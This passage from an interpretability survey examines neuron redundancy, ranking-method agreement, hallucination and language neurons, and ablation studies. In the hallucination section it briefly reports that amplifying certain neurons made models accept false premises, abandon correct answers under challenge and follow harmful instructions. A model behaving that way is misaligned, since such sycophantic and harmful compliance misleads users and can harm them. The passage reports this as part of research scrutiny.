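| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95 | 95 | 80 | 50 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95 | 95 | 80 | 80 |

On CIFAR-10, the percentage of neurons that can be removed rises with the width of the layer, because the number needed stays between about 100 and 200 in every model, whether the layer has 384 neurons or 4,096. Redundancy also depends heavily on the task. ResNet50 can lose 90 per cent of its neurons when sorting images into ten classes, but only 20 per cent when telling 102 kinds of flower apart.

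Different random samples of the same number of neurons gave nearly the same accuracy, which is why Nanda and colleagues call the redundancy diffuse. They also compared k random neurons with the first k principal components, the directions along which the layer's activations vary most. The random neurons did worse until k exceeded about 20 per cent of the layer, and then did about as well. A random sample of that size already captures most of the variation in the layer.

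When accuracy fell, the losses were concentrated in a few classes, so average accuracy understates the damage there. A neuron that seems dispensable on average may therefore matter a good deal for one kind of image.

Later work found similar results in text embeddings, the vectors that a model produces to represent whole passages for search or classification. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) randomly removed up to half of the positions in the vectors from six models. They tested 26 tasks, and performance on search and classification fell by less than 10 per cent. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that models varied widely. Two lost very little classification accuracy when their vectors were cut to 8 positions, 0.2 per cent of the original, while E5-large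 lost about 13 points when cut to 128. Some redundancy of this kind is now deliberate. Recent models such as Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding are trained so that the first part of the vector is useful on its own (*When Is 0.1% Enough?*, 2026).

A neuron ranking has to beat random subsets of the same size. If 200 random neurons predict a concept almost as well as the whole layer, good predictions from a ranking's top 200 are no evidence that the ranking method works. Shorter lists are more informative. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to separate ordinary sentences from ones they had scrambled by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They used an L1 penalty to select between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent of all the neurons in Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, then compared them with random subsets of the same size.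 The random subsets did reasonably well, but the advantage of the selected neurons grew as the lists got shorter, and about ten selected neurons were enough for a good probe. So information about grammar is widespread in these models, but some neurons carry much more of it than others.

All these experiments train a new classifier, so they measure what information is available in the activations. They do not show that the network uses that information, or that it could run without the discarded neurons. Even when the experimenters discarded 85 per cent of BERT's neurons, they did so after the full model had computed every activation.

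The grammar probes show that a probe can be good at detecting information in a model and still be a poor guide to what the model's output will express. The probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. On BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, the probe's scores and the models' probabilities correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31. This weak correlation doesn't prove that the models ignore grammatical information, since a sentence's probability also depends on its meaning and on how common its words are.

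### Wide layers that split into interchangeable chunks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, ran a stricter test. They kept a random chunk of neurons in the last hidden layer, set the rest to zero, and classified images using the network's original output weights, without retraining. They drew 500 random chunks of each size. The layer had 512 neurons in the networks for CIFAR-10 and for a simpler task, deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and 1,024 in the network for CIFAR-100.

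Small chunks did badly, and each added neuron helped a lot. Above a critical size of about 50 neurons for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, the behaviour changed. A chunk now classified almost all the training images correctly, and its error on new images followed the rule

error − best error ∝ 1/√w

where w is the size of the chunk and the best error is that of 20 wide networks averaged together. Averaging independent measurements reduces noise in the same way: four times as many measurements halve it. Doimo and colleagues call chunks above the critical size clones. A linear formula could reconstruct nearly the whole layer from one clone, and the small errors that remained were almost uncorrelated. By their count, the CIFAR-10 layer contains about five clones and the digit layer about ten.

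They also found that a clone of w neurons performs about as well as a separate network trained with only w neurons in its last layer. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, gives the accuracy of such separately trained networks, in per cent:

| Neurons in the last layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.1 | – | – |
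| 32 | 90.3 | – | – |
| 64 | 93.4 | 70.4 | – |
| 128 | 95.2 | 75.7 | – |
| 256 | 95.9 | 79.6 | – |
| 512 | 96.1 | 80.8 | 67.0 |
| 1,024 | – | 81.9 | 74.1 |
| 2,048 | – | – | 77.6 |
| 4,096 | – | – | 79.1 |
| 8,192 | – | – | 79.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the last doubling of the width adds only 0.2 points, while the first adds more than six.

The experiments in this work suggest that chunks of 50 to 200 neurons are interchangeable, though two neurons within a chunk need not resemble each other. Bi and colleagues summarised the work a little differently, as showing groups of nearly identical neurons. Both kinds of redundancy would affect a ranking in much the same way. In the CIFAR-10 layer, two lists of 128 neurons could have no neuron in common and each still classify about 95 per cent of new images correctly.

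Setting three quarters of the layer to zero shrinks the logits to roughly a quarter of their size. This makes the probabilities much more even but barely affects which logit is largest, so accuracy hardly changes, although KL divergence would show a large change.

Clones did not appear in networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer, the network misclassified about 8 per cent of its training images, and a random half of the layer could not reconstruct the other half. Nanda and colleagues did find plenty of redundancy in networks trained on ImageNet, but they gave those networks easier tasks, with between 10 and 102 classes, and trained a new probe for each. The results are compatible because a layer that needs all its neurons to distinguish 1,000 classes can need only a fraction of them to distinguish ten.

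### What produces the redundancy

Layer width is the best-supported cause of redundancy. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with fewer neurons in the last layer, the redundancy gradually disappeared. When that layer had eight neurons, a probe needed about 90 per cent of them.

The width of the earlier layers matters too. Doimo trained a wide network for CIFAR-10 with its last layer narrowed to 128 neurons. About 16 random neurons formed a clone, compared with about 350 without the narrowing. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not lower its error. So redundancy depends on the whole network's capacity relative to its task, and the width of one layer isn't enough to predict it.

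Clones appeared only when the network learned its training images perfectly and was trained with weight decay, an L2 penalty on large weights. In the CIFAR-10 network, the full layer reached zero training error at about epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Random chunks of 128 and 256 neurons reached it over the next 20 epochs or so, while the error on new images fell from 4.8 to 3.9 per cent. Without weight decay, the same architecture formed no clones. As the probe example showed, an L2 penalty is lowest when copies share the weight equally. This may be why weight decay encourages clones, but that is a guess.

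Nanda and colleagues found that dropout made almost no difference to redundancy at any strength from 0.1 to 0.8, even though it switches off random neurons during training, which should encourage the network to develop backups. A penalty on correlated neurons also made almost no difference. Training on a larger set of images increased redundancy, as did training on images altered to fool the network.

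The broader explanations are less certain. Nanda and colleagues suggest that diffuse redundancy may be inevitable in any sufficiently wide layer, though they tested only image models. Doimo and colleagues propose that wide networks perform better because they average over their clones. The 1/√w rule is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it. Clones in the trained network appear to differ by independent noise, but this doesn't show that randomness in training created them. Bi and colleagues conjecture that networks generalise best at an intermediate level of redundancy, and illustrate this with models trained to fill in hidden parts of images. For text embeddings, Takeshita and colleagues reject the earlier explanation that the models use the available space inefficiently.

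### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Random subsets give one figure for a whole layer. To describe how two particular neurons share information about a concept, researchers use partial information decomposition. It starts from mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. For two neurons X₁ and X₂ and a concept Y, it divides the information into four parts:

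I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

R is redundant information, which either neuron provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are unique information, which only one neuron provides. S is synergistic information, which the neurons provide only together.

Neurons a and b in the four-neuron network are copies of Y. Each provides one bit and together they still provide one bit, so R = 1 and the other parts are zero. In Guyon and Elisseeff's example, the class is 1 when exactly one of two variables is on (an exclusive or). Each variable provides nothing alone, but together they provide one bit, so S = 1 and the other parts are zero. Ranking neurons by removing them one at a time misses the information in the copies, and scoring each neuron by itself misses the information in the exclusive or.

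Most cases are harder, because there are three equations for four unknowns. Suppose each neuron provides 0.3 bits alone and the two provide 0.5 together. Then R must exceed S by 0.1, but R could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Choosing a value requires another rule, and a common one sets R to the smaller of the two neurons' individual amounts, here 0.3. This rule can give odd results. Suppose one neuron shows whether a word is plural, another independently shows whether it is in the past tense, and Y is the pair of facts. The neurons share nothing, yet the rule assigns one bit to redundancy and one to synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that some of the properties people want from a redundancy measure are incompatible, so no rule is best for every purpose. They add that the number of parts grows so fast with the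 number of variables that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more.

### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this approach to attention heads instead of neurons, in language models including Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. While a model wrote a 100-token answer, they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. For every pair of heads, they decomposed the information that the two current lengths provide about the two lengths at the next token. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, ranked the heads on each measure, and subtracted one rank from the other.

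Attention heads in the middle layers scored as mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers as mostly redundant. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern. In another model, Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

They tested the scores in two ways. First, they switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the next-token distribution more than switching off heads in random order. Second, they added random noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most with noise in the most synergistic heads, less with noise in random heads, and least with noise in the most redundant heads. The comparison between synergistic and redundant heads comes from this noise test, although Riedl and Rosas describe it as an ablation.

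This is what one would expect if redundant heads can cover for one another. However, the redundant heads are mostly in the early and late layers, so differences between layers could also explain the result. Adding noise to synergistic and redundant heads in the same layer would separate the two explanations. The scores also don't directly measure whether one head can replace another's function. They measure how well the strengths of two heads' outputs predict their own next values, without considering the model's answer. And because they use only pairs, they miss synergy among three or more heads. For example, if a value depended on whether an odd number of three heads were on, no pair would provide any information about it.

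Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that their results conflict with earlier pruning studies, which found that models could lose middle layers with little harm. They suggest that those studies used tasks that require little integration of information. They leave MLP neurons to future work. Scoring those the same way would be a much larger job, since a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B contains about 103 million pairs of them.

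## Rankings compared on the same labelled data

To see how far ranking methods disagree in practice, researchers have run several of them on the same model and the same labelled words.

### Separating the list from the probe

Antverg and Belinkov used multilingual BERT and words from nine languages, labelled for thirteen grammatical attributes such as number, gender and tense. They studied layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, they ranked the layer's 768 neurons in three ways: by the difference between class means (Probeless), by the weights of a linear probe, and by greedy selection with a Gaussian probe.

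They then compared the top 100 neurons of each ranking. In all 156 cases, more neurons appeared on all three lists than the 1.7 expected by chance. Probeless and the linear probe usually had the most neurons in common. The Gaussian lists differed most from the others, and also from each other. For grammatical number, the Probeless lists for Spanish and French shared 70 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance, while Gaussian lists for different languages shared almost none. A redundant layer could produce this result, because small differences in the data can change which of several similar neurons a greedy method selects.

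Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top k neurons and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that this accuracy reflects the quality of both the ranking and the probe. To separate the two, they tested both the linear and the Gaussian probe on neurons in seven orders: the three rankings, their reverses, and a random order.

For all three rankings, both probes did significantly better across the 156 cases with the top-ranked neurons than with random ones, and better with random neurons than with the bottom-ranked ones. But only about half of the individual cases followed this order. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons.

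In some cases the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random neurons, or even with the reversed rankings, than the linear probe was with its own best neurons. The likely reason is that a probe can memorise each word's label instead of detecting the attribute. To measure this, Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label and trained the probes to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, and may have memorised the words' labels.

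Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one with every ranking. This happened in most of the part-of-speech cases. Pronouns and determiners are small, closed sets of words, so a probe can do well by memorising them. Any large set of neurons is probably enough to recognise a common word, so a probe that memorises doesn't need a good ranking.

In other cases, the Gaussian probe's accuracy stalled and then fell as it received more neurons, sometimes below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The linear probe did better with random neurons in these cases than the Gaussian probe did with neurons chosen by its own ranking. This happened where few or none of the informative neurons had activations that followed a bell curve.

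A fair comparison of two lists uses the same probe for both. The linear probe did significantly better on the Gaussian list than on its own with 10 neurons, but better on its own with 50 or 150. Antverg and Belinkov suggest two reasons why the Gaussian list falls behind as it grows. The greedy method that builds it tries every neuron for first place, but examines a smaller share of the possible groups as the list gets longer. It also skips informative neurons whose activations don't follow a bell curve, because adding them does little for the Gaussian probe.

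They conclude that the Gaussian ranking is best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking for large ones. Their significance tests support the claim about small sets better than the claim about large ones. The Gaussian probe did better with the Gaussian list than with the linear one at all three lengths, including 150 neurons, where the linear probe did better with the linear list. Probeless usually gave lower probe accuracy than both, although editing its top neurons usually had the largest effect on the model's output.

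### Six methods that vote on one another

Fan and colleagues tried to judge neuron rankings without a probe. They compared rankings from Probeless, IoU, the Gaussian method and linear probes with L1, L2 and elastic-net penalties, on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLM-R. The methods ranked neurons for parts of speech, types of phrase and a few categories of meaning.

They first showed why probe accuracy is a poor guide. For parts of speech in BERT, a probe with 100 randomly chosen neurons was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the best method and 50 per cent for guessing. With 30 neurons the gap was wider, with random choice at 81 per cent and the best method at 95 per cent.

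Their alternative treats each method as a voter and asks how far the others agree with it. For M methods, where Sᵢ is the list of top neurons from method i, the simpler score is

AvgOverlap(i) = 1/(M − 1) × Σ |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ|

with the sum running over all the other methods j. This is the average Jaccard index between one list and each of the others. The second score, NeuronVote, takes order into account. Each of the other methods gives a neuron s − p points, where s is the length of the list and p is the neuron's position on it. The neurons with the most points form a consensus list, and the score is the Jaccard index between that list and the method's own.

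The table gives the results for parts of speech in BERT. The voting scores are averages over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

| Method | Probe accuracy, 30 neurons | Probe accuracy, 100 neurons | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 92% | 96% | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | – | – | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 | 93% | 96% | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 | 95% | 98% | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 91% | 95% | 0.156 | 0.365 |
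| Gaussian | – | – | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 81% | 92% | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that the methods share over 60 per cent of their top neurons. The comparison of individual pairs gives a different impression:

| Pair | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Probeless and elastic net | 66% |
| Elastic net and L1 | up to 64% |
| Probeless and L1 | 55% |
| Probeless and IoU | at most 30% |
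| L2 and the other methods | at most 29% |
| Gaussian and the other methods | little |

Only two of the fifteen pairs among the six methods exceed 60 per cent. Even Probeless, which agrees most with the others, has an average Jaccard index of only 0.269. Two lists of 50 neurons with that index share about 21 neurons, compared with about three by chance.

It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of a list or Jaccard indices. Fan and colleagues define them as plain intersections, and if they are shares of a list, 66 per cent corresponds to a Jaccard index of only 0.49. But the reported figure for random lists is less than 3 per cent, which fits the Jaccard index better, because random lists of these lengths would share about 4 per cent of their neurons on average and have a Jaccard index of about 0.02.

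Voting rests on the premise that neurons are more informative when several methods agree on them. This works only if the methods are reasonably independent. Fan and colleagues warn that methods with nearly identical rankings could form a "lobby" and skew the vote. Suppose two of the six methods always returned the same list and no other two lists shared any neurons. The two identical methods would each have an AvgOverlap of 0.2 and the other four would have zero, so the identical pair would win without support from any independent method. The elastic net and L1 are close to such a lobby, because they train the same kind of probe and both use an L1 penalty.

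Probeless trains no probe, so its agreement with L1 is better evidence. But both methods can favour neurons with large values, as they did with neuron c in the four-neuron network. Fan and colleagues also tested a variant of Probeless that divides each difference by the neuron's range. The variant's NeuronVote score for parts of speech, averaged over three layers of each of the three models, was 0.39, compared with 0.55 for the original. The rankings may therefore agree partly because they favour neurons with large activations.

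The L2 results also count against the premise that good rankings agree with other rankings. The L2 lists gave the most accurate probes at every length tested, yet L2 agreed with the other methods less than L1, the elastic net or Probeless did. This isn't decisive, because the test used a linear probe, which suits lists that come from a linear probe. But the L1 lists also come from a linear probe, and they gave less accurate results.

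Agreement also varied by layer. In BERT, the elastic net's NeuronVote score fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12. In the last layer of RoBERTa, L2 scored 0.510 and the elastic net 0.380. Fan and colleagues suspect that the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R contain many highly correlated neurons. That would explain the pattern, because L1 and L2 penalties treat correlated neurons differently.

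### The case of the hallucination neurons

The same problems arise in current language models. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in a thousand MLP neurons are enough to predict whether a model's answer is a hallucination (a plausible but false statement). In Llama-3.1-8B, they needed about nine neurons.

They asked six models trivia questions from a collection called TriviaQA, ten times each. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining to answer. They scored each neuron by its share of the MLP's output,

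‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

where hⱼ is what neuron j adds to the residual stream, h is what the whole MLP adds, and the bars denote a vector's length. They averaged this score over the tokens of the answer and trained a probe with an L1 penalty to pick out the false answers. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-neurons". They set the strength of the penalty by adding the probe's accuracy to the model's score on TriviaQA with those neurons suppressed, and choosing the setting with the highest total.

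On new answers to TriviaQA questions, these probes were right 70 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for probes with the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron probes also did better on biomedical questions and, in five of the six models, on questions about things that don't exist. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, they were right on 43 per cent of those questions, compared with 51 per cent for the random-neuron probes.

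Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They found that larger factors generally made the models more compliant, so that the models more often accepted false premises, gave up correct answers when challenged and followed harmful instructions. They also reported that the probes worked on the models before instruction tuning, which suggests that the neurons become linked to hallucination during pretraining.

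Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined these claims in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used TriviaQA, the biomedical collection BioASQ, and NQ-Open, which contains questions from the web. Their L1 probes selected between 2 and 10 of the 348,160 neurons.

Detection worked again. Cavus and colleagues measured it by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Gemma 3 the probes reached 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. Their procedure marks refusals as wrong, so a question that the model always declined to answer would count as a hallucination, and the probes may partly be detecting refusals.

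They then ran five checks on the selected neurons. Three of them concern the list for a single dataset, here in Gemma 3:

| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 (in size) with an unselected one | over 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard index between lists from resampled training data | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
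| Share of the L1 list found among the same number of top L2 neurons | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons the probe selected, 19 had a close correlate that it left out. An L1 penalty chooses more or less arbitrarily between such neurons. The figure would mean more if Cavus and colleagues had also reported how many unselected neurons have such correlates. The score may also create some of the correlation, because it divides every neuron's contribution by the same total. When that total is small, the scores of all the neurons in a layer tend to rise together.

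For the second check, they drew five new training sets at random from the original examples and trained a probe on each. The resulting neuron lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.47, which means that two lists of ten would share six or seven neurons. Two lists picked at random from about 350,000 neurons would share practically none, so the lists are unstable but far from random. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found nearly the same average, 0.467, when they retrained such probes with different random seeds on five other models.

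The L1 and L2 lists shared few neurons: one out of ten, two out of eight and none out of four. Correlated neurons would again explain this.

For the fourth check, Cavus and colleagues set the H-neurons to zero or doubled them. As a control, they intervened on the same number of random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Gemma 3, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
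|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| H-neurons set to zero | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| H-neurons doubled | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| Random neurons | 48.2 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues take the statistically significant falls of 2.4 and 0.9 points as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But their tests compare the suppressed model with the unchanged one. On TriviaQA, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point more than suppressing random neurons did. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the fall from suppressing the H-neurons.

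The direction of the effect is also odd. If these neurons cause false answers, suppressing them should raise accuracy or leave it unchanged, but accuracy fell both when they were suppressed and when they were doubled. The model may have refused more often after suppression, or the interventions may just have disrupted it. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether its general abilities suffered. Vaddi and Vaddi found that setting H-neurons to zero in three models changed the rate of false answers by 0.2 percentage points, which was not a significant effect.

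The last check compares lists across datasets and models. In Gemma 3, the lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ questions, so two lists with no neurons in common can both predict errors on the same questions. However, the probe's cut-off between "true" and "false" did not transfer to BioASQ, where its classification accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was only 54 per cent.

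Vaddi and Vaddi found much weaker transfer between more distant subjects. They trained probes on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.78 within a subject and 0.56 across subjects. But several of their tasks are classification tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of a financial sentence or deciding whether code is vulnerable. A wrong label is hardly a hallucination in the usual sense, so the probes may have failed to transfer because the errors were of different kinds.

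The claim that a handful of neurons can predict factual errors in question answering still holds, and they do so better than the same number of random neurons. There is no good evidence that these neurons cause the errors, or that they are special, since other lists of neurons also work. The claim about compliance is unresolved because neither re-examination tested it, and Gao and colleagues describe no control with random neurons for that experiment.

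### Two definitions of a language neuron

Two lists can differ even without correlated neurons, because methods sometimes define the target differently, as in the search for neurons specific to one language.

The best-known method is called LAPE. For each neuron, it measures how often the activation is positive in each language, scales these frequencies so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

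−Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the scaled frequency for language k. A neuron that is positive only on French text has an entropy of 0, while one that is positive equally often in seven languages has an entropy of log 7, or 1.95. Neurons with low entropy count as language-specific.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, pointed out that whether a neuron looks language-specific depends on which languages are in the data. A neuron that responds to both French and Italian would look specific to French if the data contained no Italian. They tried another definition, which counts a neuron as active only when its activation is above the 90th percentile. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, the two definitions selected largely different neurons. Changing the activations of either set did not consistently help the models on tasks in other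 languages.

A more detailed comparison appeared in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026). The method it proposes uses the full range of activations instead of counting how often they are positive. For each neuron and each pair of languages, it computes how much the two distributions of activations overlap:

∫ min(pₖ(v), pₗ(v)) dv

Here pₖ(v) is the density of activation value v in language k. The result is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. If one language's distribution barely overlaps with any of the others, the neuron is specific to that language. A neuron can be language-specific in this sense even if its activation is always positive or always negative, in which case LAPE would miss it.

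The researchers applied both methods to seven languages. To test a neuron, they replaced its activation with its average in the other languages. They then measured how much the model's prediction loss rose on Wikipedia text in the neuron's own language and in the others.

| Model and neurons | Number | Rise in loss, own language | Rise in loss, other languages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 | 5 |
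| Llama-3.1-8B, both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 | 203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, overlap method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 | 75 |
| SmolLM3-3B, LAPE only | 3,213 | 0.150 | 0.049 | 3 |
| SmolLM3-3B, both methods | 749 | 0.331 | 0.001 | 239 |
| SmolLM3-3B, overlap method only | 1,505 | 0.707 | 0.003 | 204 |

The Jaccard index between the two lists is 0.15 in Llama and 0.14 in SmolLM3. Both values are low, but the two Llama lists share 989 neurons, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

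These results are the best support so far for the premise behind voting, because in both models the neurons that both methods selected affected their own language most selectively. But keeping only those neurons would discard a lot. In SmolLM3, the neurons that only the overlap method found raised the loss in their own language by more than twice as much in total as the neurons both methods selected, and by about the same amount per neuron.

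The test moves the overlap method's neurons furthest because, by definition, their average in one language is far from their average in the others. To check whether this explains why the method does well, the researchers shifted random neurons by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama this raised the loss by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the neurons the overlap method selected.

The two methods differed most for English. Replacing the activations of LAPE's English neurons had no measurable effect on the loss on English text, while replacing those of the overlap method's English neurons raised it by 1.47. Between 63 and 72 per cent of the overlap method's English neurons have a negative average activation on English text, so LAPE, which counts positive activations, can't find them.

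The positive and negative English neurons also behave differently. Using the positive neurons, the researchers succeeded in switching the model's output from another language into English 96 per cent of the time, but from English into another language only 15 per cent of the time. With the negative neurons, they succeeded 71 per cent of the time into English and 75 per cent out of it.

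## Whether the neurons that carry a concept are the ones the network uses

In the four-neuron example, neuron c predicted plurals perfectly but had no effect on the output. A probe cannot show how many neurons in a real network are like this, so researchers compare how closely neurons' activations follow a concept with how much the output changes when they alter those same neurons.

### Selective neurons in image classifiers

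Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, made this comparison in image classifiers. They scored each neuron by how strongly it prefers one class of images:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₀) / (m₁ + m₀)

Here m₁ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and m₀ is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active only for cats scores 1.

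They then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss on new images rose. They used a small network for handwritten digits and two convolutional networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. A convolutional network applies the same detector at every position in an image, and they counted all the outputs of one detector as a single neuron.

The rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095 in the digit network. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, deleting selective neurons did no more harm than deleting unselective ones. Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, an article for general readers, that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with no obvious preference.

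Pooling neurons from different layers may be part of the explanation. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 3 and 4 points, respectively. Two neurons in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 0.5 and 1 point. Within each layer, deleting the more selective neuron lowers accuracy more, but across all four neurons, deleting the more selective ones lowers it less, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

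Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that later layers of small networks were generally more selective, but deleting their neurons did less harm, probably because many of them were redundant. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, they had to delete about 250 of the most informative neurons to stop the network classifying images, although 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. Within a single layer, deleting the most informative neurons usually did the most damage.

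Simpson's paradox can't explain everything, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately. In their CIFAR-10 network, the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. But their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Amjad and colleagues also found only a weak relationship in networks trained with batch normalisation.

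A weak correlation can also come from noisy deletion scores. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons in a language model by deleting them, once on each half of the data. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.059 for single neurons, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100. With scores this noisy, even a perfect predictor of importance would correlate weakly with them. It is unclear how far this applies to the 2018 result, since deleting one detector from an image network is a much larger change than deleting one neuron from a language model.

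### Small overall losses and large losses for one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They studied AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Deleting a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Deleting a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

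Every class had the same number of test images, so overall accuracy was the average of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 50 points on one class therefore lowers the average by 50/365, or 0.14 points.

This is why both groups can be right. Suppose deleting neuron A lowers accuracy by 40 points on one class and doesn't affect the others, while deleting neuron B lowers it by half a point on every class. Overall accuracy falls by 0.11 points without A and by 0.5 without B. A is more selective and looks less important by this measure, but the network can barely recognise one kind of place without it. Zhou and colleagues found that deleting more selective neurons did less harm to overall accuracy but more harm to the class that suffered most.

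The worst loss among 365 classes will be above zero by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. As a control, Zhou and colleagues deleted random directions, each a mixture of many neurons, and found smaller worst losses than for single neurons. They also used selectivity to predict which class each deletion would harm most. A classifier fitted to neurons from three networks predicted the class correctly for 38 per cent of the neurons in two others, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random guess.

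Recognising a class still depends on more than one neuron. Deleting the five most damaging neurons for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40. Deleting random groups of the same size made almost no difference.

Training with dropout on the layer greatly reduced the worst losses, which suggests that the network had spread information about each class over more neurons. But Nanda and colleagues found that dropout barely changed how many random neurons a probe needs. These results are compatible because a new probe can learn new weights for the remaining neurons, while Zhou and colleagues kept the network's original weights.

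Language models also have neurons that matter for some tasks and hardly at all for others. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 46 tasks, using attribution scores to find the neurons that matter for each task. Deleting the neurons for a language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4 per cent, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. The models then made grammatical mistakes but still mostly reasoned correctly. Language neurons were the most specific of the groups tested.

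*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found a similar effect in the older model GPT-2 using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Some features were active mainly when a particular name was the right answer. Deleting one of these features lowered that name's lead over the wrong name by an average of 0.67 logits, but had almost no effect when another name was right. Deleting the top five together lowered the average lead over all prompts only from 3.71 to 3.47 logits.

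### Training networks to be less selective

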